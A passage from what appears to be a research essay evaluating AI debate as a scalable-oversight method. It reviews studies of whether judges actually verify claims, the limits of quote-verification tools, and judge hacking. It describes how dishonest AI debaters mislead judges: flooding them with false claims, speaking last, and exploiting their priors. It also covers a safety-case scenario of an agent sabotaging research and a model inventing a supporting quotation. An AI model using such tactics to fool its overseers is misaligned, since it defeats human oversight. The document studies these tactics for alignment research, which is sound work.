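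A developer with no answer key might still notice one side winning nearly every debate. The slower failure that occurred without Bob would be much harder to spot, because the rising reward made training appear to be going well.

Supporters of debate can reasonably argue that success on many kinds of scorable task would make success elsewhere more likely. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suggest using a more powerful judge's verdicts in place of the truth on tasks without known answers. Both would help, though a more powerful judge misled by the same cues would mark the weaker judge's mistakes as correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested debate on code and logic puzzles, treats transfer to less checkable subjects as a hypothesis. Developers could better predict whether debate will transfer if they knew how often judges had checked the deciding claim.

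### Where the case for debate relies on leaf claims

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and has to show, among other things, that an agent that debates well will mostly give correct answers.

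Since the developer cannot check the answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure that nobody could run in practice. In this procedure, every possible argument and counterargument is produced, and human judges, or a model that imitates them, assess every leaf claim. The developer has to argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

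The second part depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry about systematic error, such as when a claim plays on judges' biases or emotions. They suggest using trial debates as evidence that this error is small. In mathematics, researchers could compare people's judgements with the truth, but the results might not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, researchers could only look for known biases and ask whether the judgements seem reasonable. Buhl and colleagues do not know how small the systematic error must be, and they expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

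Trial debates can show whether judges can verify individual claims only if researchers score the judgements on leaf claims. Final accuracy of 84%, for example, would not show this, because a judge who never checks the claims can reach the same figure.

Even correct judgements of leaf claims would not be enough to establish the argument. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater might define a term differently in different sub-claims. For example, one sub-claim might call an experiment successful because it ran to the end, while another says that successful experiments confirm the hypothesis. A judge who sees each claim separately, with its own definition, could correctly accept both without noticing that the argument combining them fails.

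In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving looks for a way to tolerate some systematic error. He assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones, and lets Bob overrule the judges' answers on up to that fraction. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds after Bob's changes, so her conclusion cannot depend on a few answers that might be wrong.

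Judges' error rate is hard to measure because it depends on which questions are counted. Trained debaters would seek out the claims that judges get wrong, so an error rate measured on ordinary questions would be a poor guide to the rate on the questions judges actually face. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure the error rate without true answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply was to pay for better answers, such as from larger teams of experts with more time. Another was to raise the assumed error rate until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, but this chooses a rate that lets the system progress instead of one that is safe.

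Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata address the same danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), showing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that judges must be reliable on the worst claims debaters can reach, and they propose juries of varied judges as a partial remedy. Consistent with this concern, Carro and colleagues found that when most members of a panel were copies of one model with the same false belief, majority voting preserved the mistake and adding judges did not help.

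In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the debaters defended fixed statements and could not search for claims the judges would get wrong, so Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about the average case. The final accuracy in the story experiments is also an average, taken over questions the experimenters chose.

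## What a verified quote settles and what it leaves to trust

The judges in the hidden-text experiments could be certain only that particular words appear in the story. Everything else in the transcript came from a debater who wanted to win. What we can conclude about the judges' ability to check claims depends on whether their accuracy came from the quotations or from the arguments around them.

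### How the quote tool works

The software Khan and colleagues used checked only the words a debater had marked with a pair of tags. If they matched the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, it labelled them verified. It skipped words in ordinary quotation marks, and judges were told not to trust those. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. Debaters were told that unverified quotations would count against them and that exposing an opponent's misleading quotation would count in their favour.

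A match proves only that the quoted words occur in that order somewhere in the story. Alice's two quotations about the valve would both pass, although one is a lie and the other is cut short. Because the software ignores punctuation, a debater could quote the question "Dessa shut the valve?" as a statement and still get the verified label.

Even a complete and honest quotation can leave the dispute open. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gives an example from a story about humans trapped on an alien ship. The question asks for the ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged,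 and the quote tool would have verified it for both. One writer took the line at face value. The other reasoned that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, so the masters were probably bounty hunters.

The writer with the right answer also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That is a strong argument, but no quotation can show that something is missing from a text. Human judges had a similar problem in the consultancies run by Khan and colleagues. In 74% of their wrong verdicts, they had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. When their questions turned up nothing, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed.

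Genuine quotes often fail to fully support the claims attached to them, even when the writer isn't trying to win a debate. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests medical claims that language models backed with word-for-word quotes. For claims with at least one quote that passed the matching check, another model judged whether the quotes supported the claim. By a strict standard, they supported 36% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims, 62% of GPT-5.4 mini's and 79% of GPT-5 mini's. By a lenient standard, they supported between 87% and nearly 100%. Longer claims did worse for two of the three models. GPT-5.4 mini's quotes strictly supported 77% of its claims of under 25 words, but about 52% of its longer ones. A debater defending a wrong answer has a reason to make claims that go even further beyond their quotes.

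### Extracts helped readers, but arguments did not

The first debate experiments on QuALITY separated quotations from arguments and let the judge look at the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories and defend assigned answers. For each answer, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three extracts of up to 250 characters. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

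The 194 judges had 90 seconds for each question. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with both sides' extracts, or the story with the extracts and the arguments. Clicking an extract took them to its place in the story.

For about half the questions, two separate tests had identified the same wrong option as tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the extracts were significantly more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference, and nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to mistrust them.

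The most likely explanation is that the extracts showed judges where to look. Judges could not read a 5,000-word story in ninety seconds, but they could find a highlighted sentence and read the lines around it. The number of extracts may also have swayed judges, since each additional extract raised the rate at which they chose an answer by 2.8 percentage points, or 4.2 points when they also saw arguments.

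The arguments in this study did not respond to each other, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need rebuttals, so for the two-turn study they hired writers to attack the existing arguments. They chose the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. With the story and extracts, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. When they also read the arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. Adding the counter-arguments barely changed the results, with 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong.

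Parrish and colleagues then changed the incentives so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either set of incentives. Two raters gave the arguments and counter-arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, so poor writing is not an obvious explanation.

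These judges could look things up in the story, so they may have had little need for anyone else's reading of it. The null results therefore do not rule out a benefit for judges who cannot see the story.

### Debate when the judge cannot see the story

Khan and colleagues withheld the story from the judges. Their debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge.

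| Help available to the judge | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The 60% figure for people judging without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the rise to 88% is approximate. The model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing without the story and reading it. People knew fairly well when to trust their verdicts. In debates where they read a finished transcript, they had at least 75% confidence in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right.

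Verified quotations alone cannot explain debate's lead, because the consultants used the same tool. A model judge facing a consultant did little better than chance. With an accuracy of 54%, a judge that accepted 90% of the right answers would also have accepted 82% of the wrong ones. Consultants with wrong answers often found genuine passages that seemed to support them and avoided the ones that would have proved them wrong. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote those passages. The size of debate's advantage depends on how often the consultant misleads, and Zhang and colleagues note that these experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

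In one version of the experiment, people could question the debaters after each round, and they were exactly as accurate as the people who read a finished transcript. Model judges did worse when a model asked questions during the debate. Khan and colleagues call the human result surprising, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. If the judges were looking for a deciding claim to check, questions should have helped them, because they could have asked Alice to explain the wrench or asked Bob for the sentence before his quotation.

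The debaters' choice of passages mattered much more. In 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly, often overlooking one that would clearly have proved the point. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. These percentages overlap because a verdict could have several causes. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges during the preparatory experiments, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

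### Why more persuasive debaters helped

The study's best-known result is that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made a debater more persuasive by having it write several arguments, up to 32 in some versions, and keeping the one that a second model rated most likely to win. The second model, like the judge, had no access to the story. It compared each argument with a dummy reply that only asserted the other answer.

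In a debate about whether a narrator sees a character called Gorb as a hero, one argument quotes the narrator's words "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" and says they signify "a definitive lack of faith or admiration". The model that selected arguments gave this one a 99.98% chance of winning, against about 95% for another candidate. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the text, but the judge has to decide whether the argument interprets them correctly.

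Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters and rated them with Elo, which estimates chess players' skill from their wins and losses. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended right answers, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, the model judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters. The effect was the opposite for consultants, because greater persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones.

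This is encouraging for debate, since developers can train a system to win without knowing the right answers. But the more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotations. Khan and colleagues think this is probably one reason for GPT-4-Turbo's higher rating. The judge was told to distrust unverified quotations, so a debater could become more persuasive just by copying accurately. Better quotations may therefore explain part of the link between persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy, without the judge getting any better at assessing what debaters said about them.

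Khan and colleagues also warn against choosing debaters by the judge's accuracy. Their models tended to concede when assigned the wrong answer, which makes the judge more accurate without the judge having to check the story. The researchers instead chose instructions by how often debaters won, and tried to discourage concessions.

### Quotations without arguments

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues report a test that comes closer to separating evidence from argument. They let the debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. They conclude that any use of the debaters' own prose helps the side with the wrong answer. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such transcripts more natural to read and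 are likely to use language models this way.

The simplest explanation is that much of debate's benefit comes from finding evidence. Two motivated readers search a long text and show the judge the passages that matter. The side with the right answer usually has better passages to choose from, so it does well when the judge sees only passages. The side with the wrong answer needs prose to explain away its opponent's quotations. Holland and colleagues raise a similar concern about oversight in general, that the framing of truthful evidence can steer how a person interprets it.

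Some evidence from people is consistent with this. Adding arguments to extracts did not help the judges in either study by Parrish and colleagues. In the detective-story debates run by Liu and colleagues, people who reasoned from physical evidence tended to identify the culprit more often. But accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the four stories, so differences in difficulty may explain some of that pattern.

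But the appendix test leaves open whether competition is necessary. Even without arguments, each debater was choosing passages to defeat an opponent, and that rivalry may be why the decisive ones were quoted. The result also comes from a single model judge, which may have been unusually easy to sway with prose. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. And if the debaters kept the same word limits, dropping the arguments would have left room to quote more of the story.

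Averages may also hide questions where arguments help the right side. When the right answer depends on a large inference, somebody has to explain the inference. For example, a judge who saw only quotations from the alien ship would not learn that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

### Why the quotes-only result is still about verdicts

In the quotes-only condition, the judge sees only genuine evidence but still just chooses between two answers, so the condition is not a test of verification. Suppose Alice and Bob can only quote from the story about the valve. Alice submits Maro's denial and "She had shut the valve herself". Bob submits "Maro taking the wrench from her and turning until it stopped". The judge picks Maro, and the experiment records a correct verdict.

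The judge may have worked out that Maro was lying and that Dessa's belief was mistaken, or may have thought that Bob's quotation sounded more like the climax of a story. Nobody asked whether Maro's denial was true, or what stopped when he turned the wrench. Removing the arguments makes claims harder to score, because the debaters no longer state any. The judge has to infer the answer from the quotations, and the experiment doesn't record whether that inference was sound.

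By the formula from the previous section, *A* = *v*·*c* + (1 − *v*)·*u*, accuracy can rise even if judges can check the deciding claim no more often than before. Suppose that removing the arguments raises final accuracy from 76% to 86%, and that the judge is right 95% of the time when they can check the deciding claim. If the judge guesses in the other debates, the share of debates in which they can check it must have risen from about 58% to 80%. But final accuracy would rise by the same amount if that share stayed at 40% and the judge's accuracy in the remaining debates rose from about 63% to 80% because there was less misleading prose.

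The claim that judges succeed by finding evidence is therefore also an interpretation. It fits the quotes-only result, the errors that Khan and colleagues traced to poor quotations, and the judges' own accounts. It does not establish how reliably judges can tell a supported claim from an unsupported one once they have the evidence.

### Judges who trust the label

A string match is useful only if the judge takes it into account. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. To measure the problem, they took finished transcripts for 150 questions and either removed the tags from one side's quotations or relabelled verified quotations as unverified. With their early instructions to the judge, accuracy stayed about the same after either change, so the judge was ignoring the labels.

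They then explained the labels more clearly and told the judge to think about them before deciding. After that, the judge's accuracy was high when they marked the wrong side's quotations as unverified and low when they marked the right side's that way. The judge was now following its instructions, which gives debaters a reason not to invent quotations. But only the labels in these transcripts had changed, so the judge was in effect relying on the software to check the quotations. That is reasonable when the only issue is whether words occur in a story, but no such software exists for checking whether Maro is lying.

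More recent models can also misjudge quoted evidence when they have to compare it with the source themselves. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a test with legal citations in which researchers changed the page number so that the cited page no longer supported the quotation. In one example, they attributed a passage about reading statements "in context" to a page about casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a sentence that it said was on the page. Exact matching would have caught the missing words, but not a real sentence that failed to support the legal point.

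### How far the result reaches

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a rival story. They expect debates on other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They also point out that a strong model may know things it cannot easily cite, and that a scientific question may require evidence from many publications instead of one short story.

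One critic thought the paper's abstract claimed too much and should have limited the finding to QuALITY and to debaters who know more than an otherwise similar judge, because future AI systems may also reason better than their supervisors. One of the researchers agreed that debate needed testing on other subjects, but defended hidden text as a good substitute until models became more capable. The researcher also said it would count against debate if stronger debaters later failed to help a GPT-4 judge on questions they could answer much better than the judge could.

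*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly notes that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas a superhuman system might also outmatch people in reasoning and persuasion. The paper reports that when nothing was hidden, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge without a debate.

Debate has also outperformed consultancy on real-world claims, not just on fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. But the study again measured whether people reached the right final judgement.

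### Later model debates on the same stories

Later work on QuALITY has mostly asked whether training debaters to win makes judges more accurate. Around the same time as Khan and colleagues, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained debaters for single-turn debates and found that the judge did not become more accurate as they became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) kept the hidden story and the verified quotations, and trained a model by having it debate copies of itself. The judge was a model also trained for the task, and its accuracy rose by about 4%, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls modest.

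Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy again in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using a different model family, Qwen 2.5. They began with 35 short instructions for debaters, from "You use logical deduction to win debates" to "You lie". Over 20 rounds, they kept the instructions that won most often and had a model write variations on them. In a run with the smallest model and ten questions, verdicts were again more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings, with a correlation of 0.89.

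This supports the trend but is not a direct replication. The correlation covers all types of instruction, including one that the researchers deliberately kept bad as a control, which may have made the relationship look stronger. The debates were also probably easier, because the wrong answer was whichever option came next in the dataset instead of the most tempting one.

The instructions to debaters and judge also don't mention verified quotations. Judges still became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, so the trend does not seem to depend on a quote tool. This does not necessarily contradict the warning about rival stories, since small models may be poor at inventing them. In a run with 100 questions, instructions based on logic led for most of the contest, but those based on deception overtook them in the last two rounds. Because no quotations were marked as genuine, judges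 in these debates had to rely on other clues in the debaters' words to reach the right answer.

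## How judges can reach the right verdict without checking claims

Most indirect cues in a debate come from how the debaters argue, but one comes from what the judge already believed. Each cue makes the right verdict more likely under certain conditions, which a skilled liar can often change.

### Five indirect cues

A judge finds a claim more credible when the opponent doesn't answer it, as with the staff costs in the library example. Inferring truth from silence is sound if the opponent wants to win, knows the facts and has room to reply, but a liar can make more false claims than the opponent has room to refute. If a turn allows 750 characters, a false claim takes 100 to state, and a refutation with a quotation takes 250, a liar can fit seven false claims into one turn and the opponent can refute only three of them in the next. A liar who speaks last can also add a claim that the opponent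 has no chance to answer.

When one debater exposes the other's lie, judges tend to distrust everything else the liar said. They have checked one claim and are extending the result to claims nobody has checked. This works if the debater with the right answer never says anything false. But in the valve debate, Bob might carelessly call the pump brand new, and Alice could quote the line about its age. The judge would have caught Bob in a falsehood even though he was right that Maro shut the valve. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to penalise lies heavily, but judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Some of those verdicts were wrong, because the honest debater had misread the story or because the dishonest one persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. At least one honest debater lied on purpose while arguing for the right answer.

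If a debater finds it harder to defend a falsehood than the truth, the judge can use the difference in skill as a cue. The judge may notice that an argument is thin or evasive without being able to check its claims. Training a debater to win from either side can remove this difference. The honest side may even argue worse if the truth is complicated and the lie is simple.

Style, which includes confidence, fluency and length, can indicate who is telling the truth if people write differently when they lie. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer over their turns, so they withheld both speeches from the judge until both debaters had finished. Other signs are easier for a liar to imitate, and rhetoric can help either side, as it did in the rewritten detective-story debates.

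A judge's prior beliefs favour one answer before anyone has argued for it. Sometimes these beliefs are real knowledge, which the judge can use to check a claim. For example, a judge who remembers Concorde can reject the claim that no supersonic airliner ever flew. More often the judge has only a sense of what is plausible, and a liar can choose a falsehood that fits it. Hiding a story from the judge removes most of the knowledge, but the judge still has expectations about how stories usually go.

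### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues provide the most detailed record of people judging debates between people. Their 19 participants (12 undergraduates from the debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student) all took turns as debaters and judges. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions, some with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters or consultant.

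| Condition | Sessions | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 362 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 402 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 127 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 169 | 80% |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the study, when the group of participants had also changed. Debate's 84% is fairly close to the maximum that could be expected. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge who knew the story would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

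The main results also exclude the questions easiest to settle with a quotation, which *QuALITY*'s untimed readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context. One extract would therefore rarely have been enough for the remaining questions. Yet debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 characters. Judges had to piece together a few short extracts, and they depended on the debaters to explain what happened in between. Michael and colleagues likewise conclude that judges relied on their exchanges with the experts rather than prolonging debates until they understood large parts of the story themselves.

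### More quotation, worse verdicts

Judges of human consultancies saw more of the story than judges of human debates, because consultants quoted more per round and the sessions lasted longer. Consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average. Their judges were still right less often, though the extra text should have helped if judges succeeded mainly by reading extracts and checking claims against them.

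Michael and colleagues suggest that this is because a consultant's claims are inherently untrustworthy and need a lot of evidence. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes anything to support it. If so, part of debate's advantage comes from an indirect cue. The researchers also describe a more cautious rule, under which judges would decide only when one side had given positive proof. They acknowledge that this rule would give up some of the power of the 2018 proposal, which treats a failure to refute as reliable proof.

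But the amount of quotation is a poor measure of its quality. Debate judges may have done better because they saw better evidence, which would be consistent with the quotes-only test by Khan and colleagues. In that case, they may have checked more claims themselves, whereas judges who credited claims because they went unrefuted were trusting the opponent to check them.

Two sessions on the same question have elements of both. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. A consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven turns, repeatedly citing Pashkov's remark that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". When the judge asked what evidence the other side might use, the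 consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested with arms and called the scapegoat theory a tough sell. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something, but still gave the wrong answer a probability of 60%.

The honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice he stole from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The judge assigned the right answer a probability of 99%. The invoice is good evidence that Pashkov framed the Cubans, and the judge could see it directly, but whether he sold them the arms for that purpose is a separate claim. The judge explained that the scapegoating felt like the twist at the end, that the evidence for it came later in the story, and that the opponent "hasn't contested any of it". The judge therefore reached the verdict partly by checking a quotation and partly by relying on an expectation about stories and the opponent's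 silence, but the experiment recorded it simply as correct. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so they do not show how common this kind of reasoning was.

### When the liar is bad at lying

The GPT-4 sessions provide clearer evidence that judges relied on a cue. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right at least as often as judges of human consultancies, despite seeing less than half as much new text. They saw roughly 700 characters of it, because GPT-4 quoted little and often repeated itself.

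The way GPT-4 defended wrong answers seems to explain this result. Human consultants defending wrong answers fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies reveal when the model is defending the wrong answer, while a judge who catches no lie may still doubt an honest consultant.

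Participants learned to exploit this weakness. In feedback sessions, they advised one another to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, because its training might lead it to reveal the right answer, and to look for quotations that had little to do with the argument around them. The first technique doesn't involve checking any claim, while the second comes closer because the judge compares a claim with its evidence, but it works only on a debater who chooses quotations badly. Training a model to win debates would discourage both mistakes.

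The human debates have a milder version of the same problem. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early. Some of the 84% may therefore reflect mistakes by the dishonest side.

### What the error labels cover

Michael and colleagues also examined every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. These are the labels that bear most on checking:

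| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 21% | – |
| Judge decided on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Honest side said something false and was exposed | 8% | 4% |
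| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

In 11 of the 24 mistakes in debates, the honest debater could have used the story better, and in nine the judge overlooked an argument that was already in the transcript. These were the two most common causes, and they seem encouraging because better debaters and more careful judges might have avoided many of the mistakes. Michael and colleagues take this view, although they point out that dishonest debaters would presumably improve too.

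The labels cover only the debates that judges got wrong, so they cannot show how well judges verify claims. Judges reached the right verdict in 130 debates, and nobody went back to check which claims they had assessed correctly. If the dishonest debater made five false claims in each of the 154 debates, there would be 770 false claims, with at most 120 of them in labelled debates. Calculating a false-acceptance rate requires all 770, including those the judge believed before reaching the right verdict for another reason. The labels would be the same whether judges had checked the deciding claim in all 130 correct debates or in none, so they cannot distinguish between the three hypothetical judges who each score 84%.

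Even as an account of what went wrong, the labels lack a comparison with the debates that honest debaters won. Honest debaters may have used evidence poorly in 46% of those too, in which case poor use of evidence would be a common feature of these debates and not a particular cause of error. The researchers also applied about 2.4 labels per wrong debate, so a judge who missed a clear argument may also have had a false intuition and stopped after one round. The percentages don't distinguish judges who could not have checked the deciding claim from those who could have but did not.

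The study's feedback form came closer to testing whether judges can verify claims. After each session, debaters rated from 1 to 5 whether the judge had decided for the right reasons, and judges rated the soundness of their own reasoning on the same scale. They rated correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, but they judged the reasoning as a whole and already knew the right answer.

### Unfamiliar facts without sources

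Judges bring more prior beliefs to debates about real facts and, in the main human experiments, have less evidence they can check. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Ninety-two people read one debate alone and answered the same question before and after it, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

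The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and could write up to 100 words per turn. Their instructions included no source material and no tool for confirming quotations, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. Participants could compare the arguments only with one another and with their own knowledge.

One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that it funded research and then decided such flights were not viable. The first debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The second replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. A participant who remembered Concorde could dismiss this reply immediately, but one who did not had to choose between two confident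 assertions.

The rules may have made the false side easier to spot. To keep the two positions distinct, the researchers required each debater to argue from a broader belief about the subject. The debater with the false statement therefore had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Without this rule, that debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did.

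After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. With consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. This is good evidence that debate helped the people who read it, but weaker evidence that it helps more than consultancy. The debate group's accuracy started ten points lower, which left more room to improve, and chance could easily produce a nine-point difference at the end between two groups this small. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly.

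Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had read about. The sample is too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the groups, but the result is what one would expect if people took a general belief from the debate, such as that supersonic airliners existed, and answered from that instead of checking the specific claim.

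Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges probably knew many of the facts from training, which left debate little to add. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% because it chose whichever argument came first about 70% of the time, regardless of which was true. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, and Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Because the true side came first in half the transcripts, this preference produced a score near 50%, about the same as guessing.

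### Contested facts with citations

Citations do not let judges check a claim if the judges cannot read the sources. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, copies of GPT-4o debated 121 claims about COVID-19 and cited web pages. The researchers collected the top 15 search results for each claim, aiming to include both misinformation and reliable pages, and had GPT-4o expand the short search extracts to give debaters more to cite. A debater could therefore report its material faithfully and still cite a detail that GPT-4o had added. Judges could not consult the sources and had to rely on the debaters' descriptions. Instructions for some of the model judges described evidence as verified if it came with a highlighted phrase and a web address, which is a much weaker test than matching a quotation to a text.

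Access to the sources would not always have been enough. In one debate, a model judge had to decide whether the virus is genetically dissimilar to coronaviruses found in pangolins. One debater cited a similarity of 90.32% and the other cited 91%, so the dispute was about what counts as dissimilar, which neither percentage could settle. The first debater then stated, without a citation, that virologists typically require more than 95% before they call viruses closely related. The judge sided with that debater, which was wrong according to the answer key.

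Debate still raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over 448 sessions. The comparison with consultancy is less certain because all 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice, although they started with about the same accuracy.

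The breakdown of the consultancies makes it possible to calculate something closer to verifiability. Each consultant argued that a single factual claim was true or that it was false, so the results give separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect positions:

| Consultant's position | Judges who agreed beforehand | Judges who agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
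| Incorrect (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

Consultants persuaded about as many judges to accept incorrect positions as correct ones. Judges ended up accepting more correct positions than incorrect ones, but that gap came from what they believed before the consultant said anything. The final accuracy of 60% would not have shown this by itself.

The debates have no equivalent breakdown, because the judge in every debate must choose between one correct and one incorrect position. Calculating the two rates for claims within a debate would require a record of which claims the judge believed. These judges gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written explanation of their decision.

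## Whether judges check claims when they are able to

A judge who has all the evidence can still take a debater's word for a claim. The formula for final accuracy, *A* = *v*·*c* + (1 − *v*)·*u*, assumed that a judge who can check the deciding claim always does. To allow for judges who don't, *v* has to be the share of debates in which the judge could check the deciding claim, multiplied by the share of those debates in which the judge does check it. Suppose a judge could check it in 90% of debates, is right 95% of the time after checking, and otherwise guesses. Final accuracy is just over 90% if the judge always checks when possible, but about 62% if the judge checks in only 30% of those debates.

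Hidden-text debates cannot separate claims about the story that the judge had no way to check from claims the judge could have checked but did not. Telling them apart requires debates in which the judge sees the whole problem.

### With and without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debates in which the judge had the same material as the debaters with debates in which it did not. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden text. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

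When there was a hidden text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with a debate than when answering alone. Without a hidden text, debate improved GPT-3.5's accuracy, made no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered accuracy for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5.

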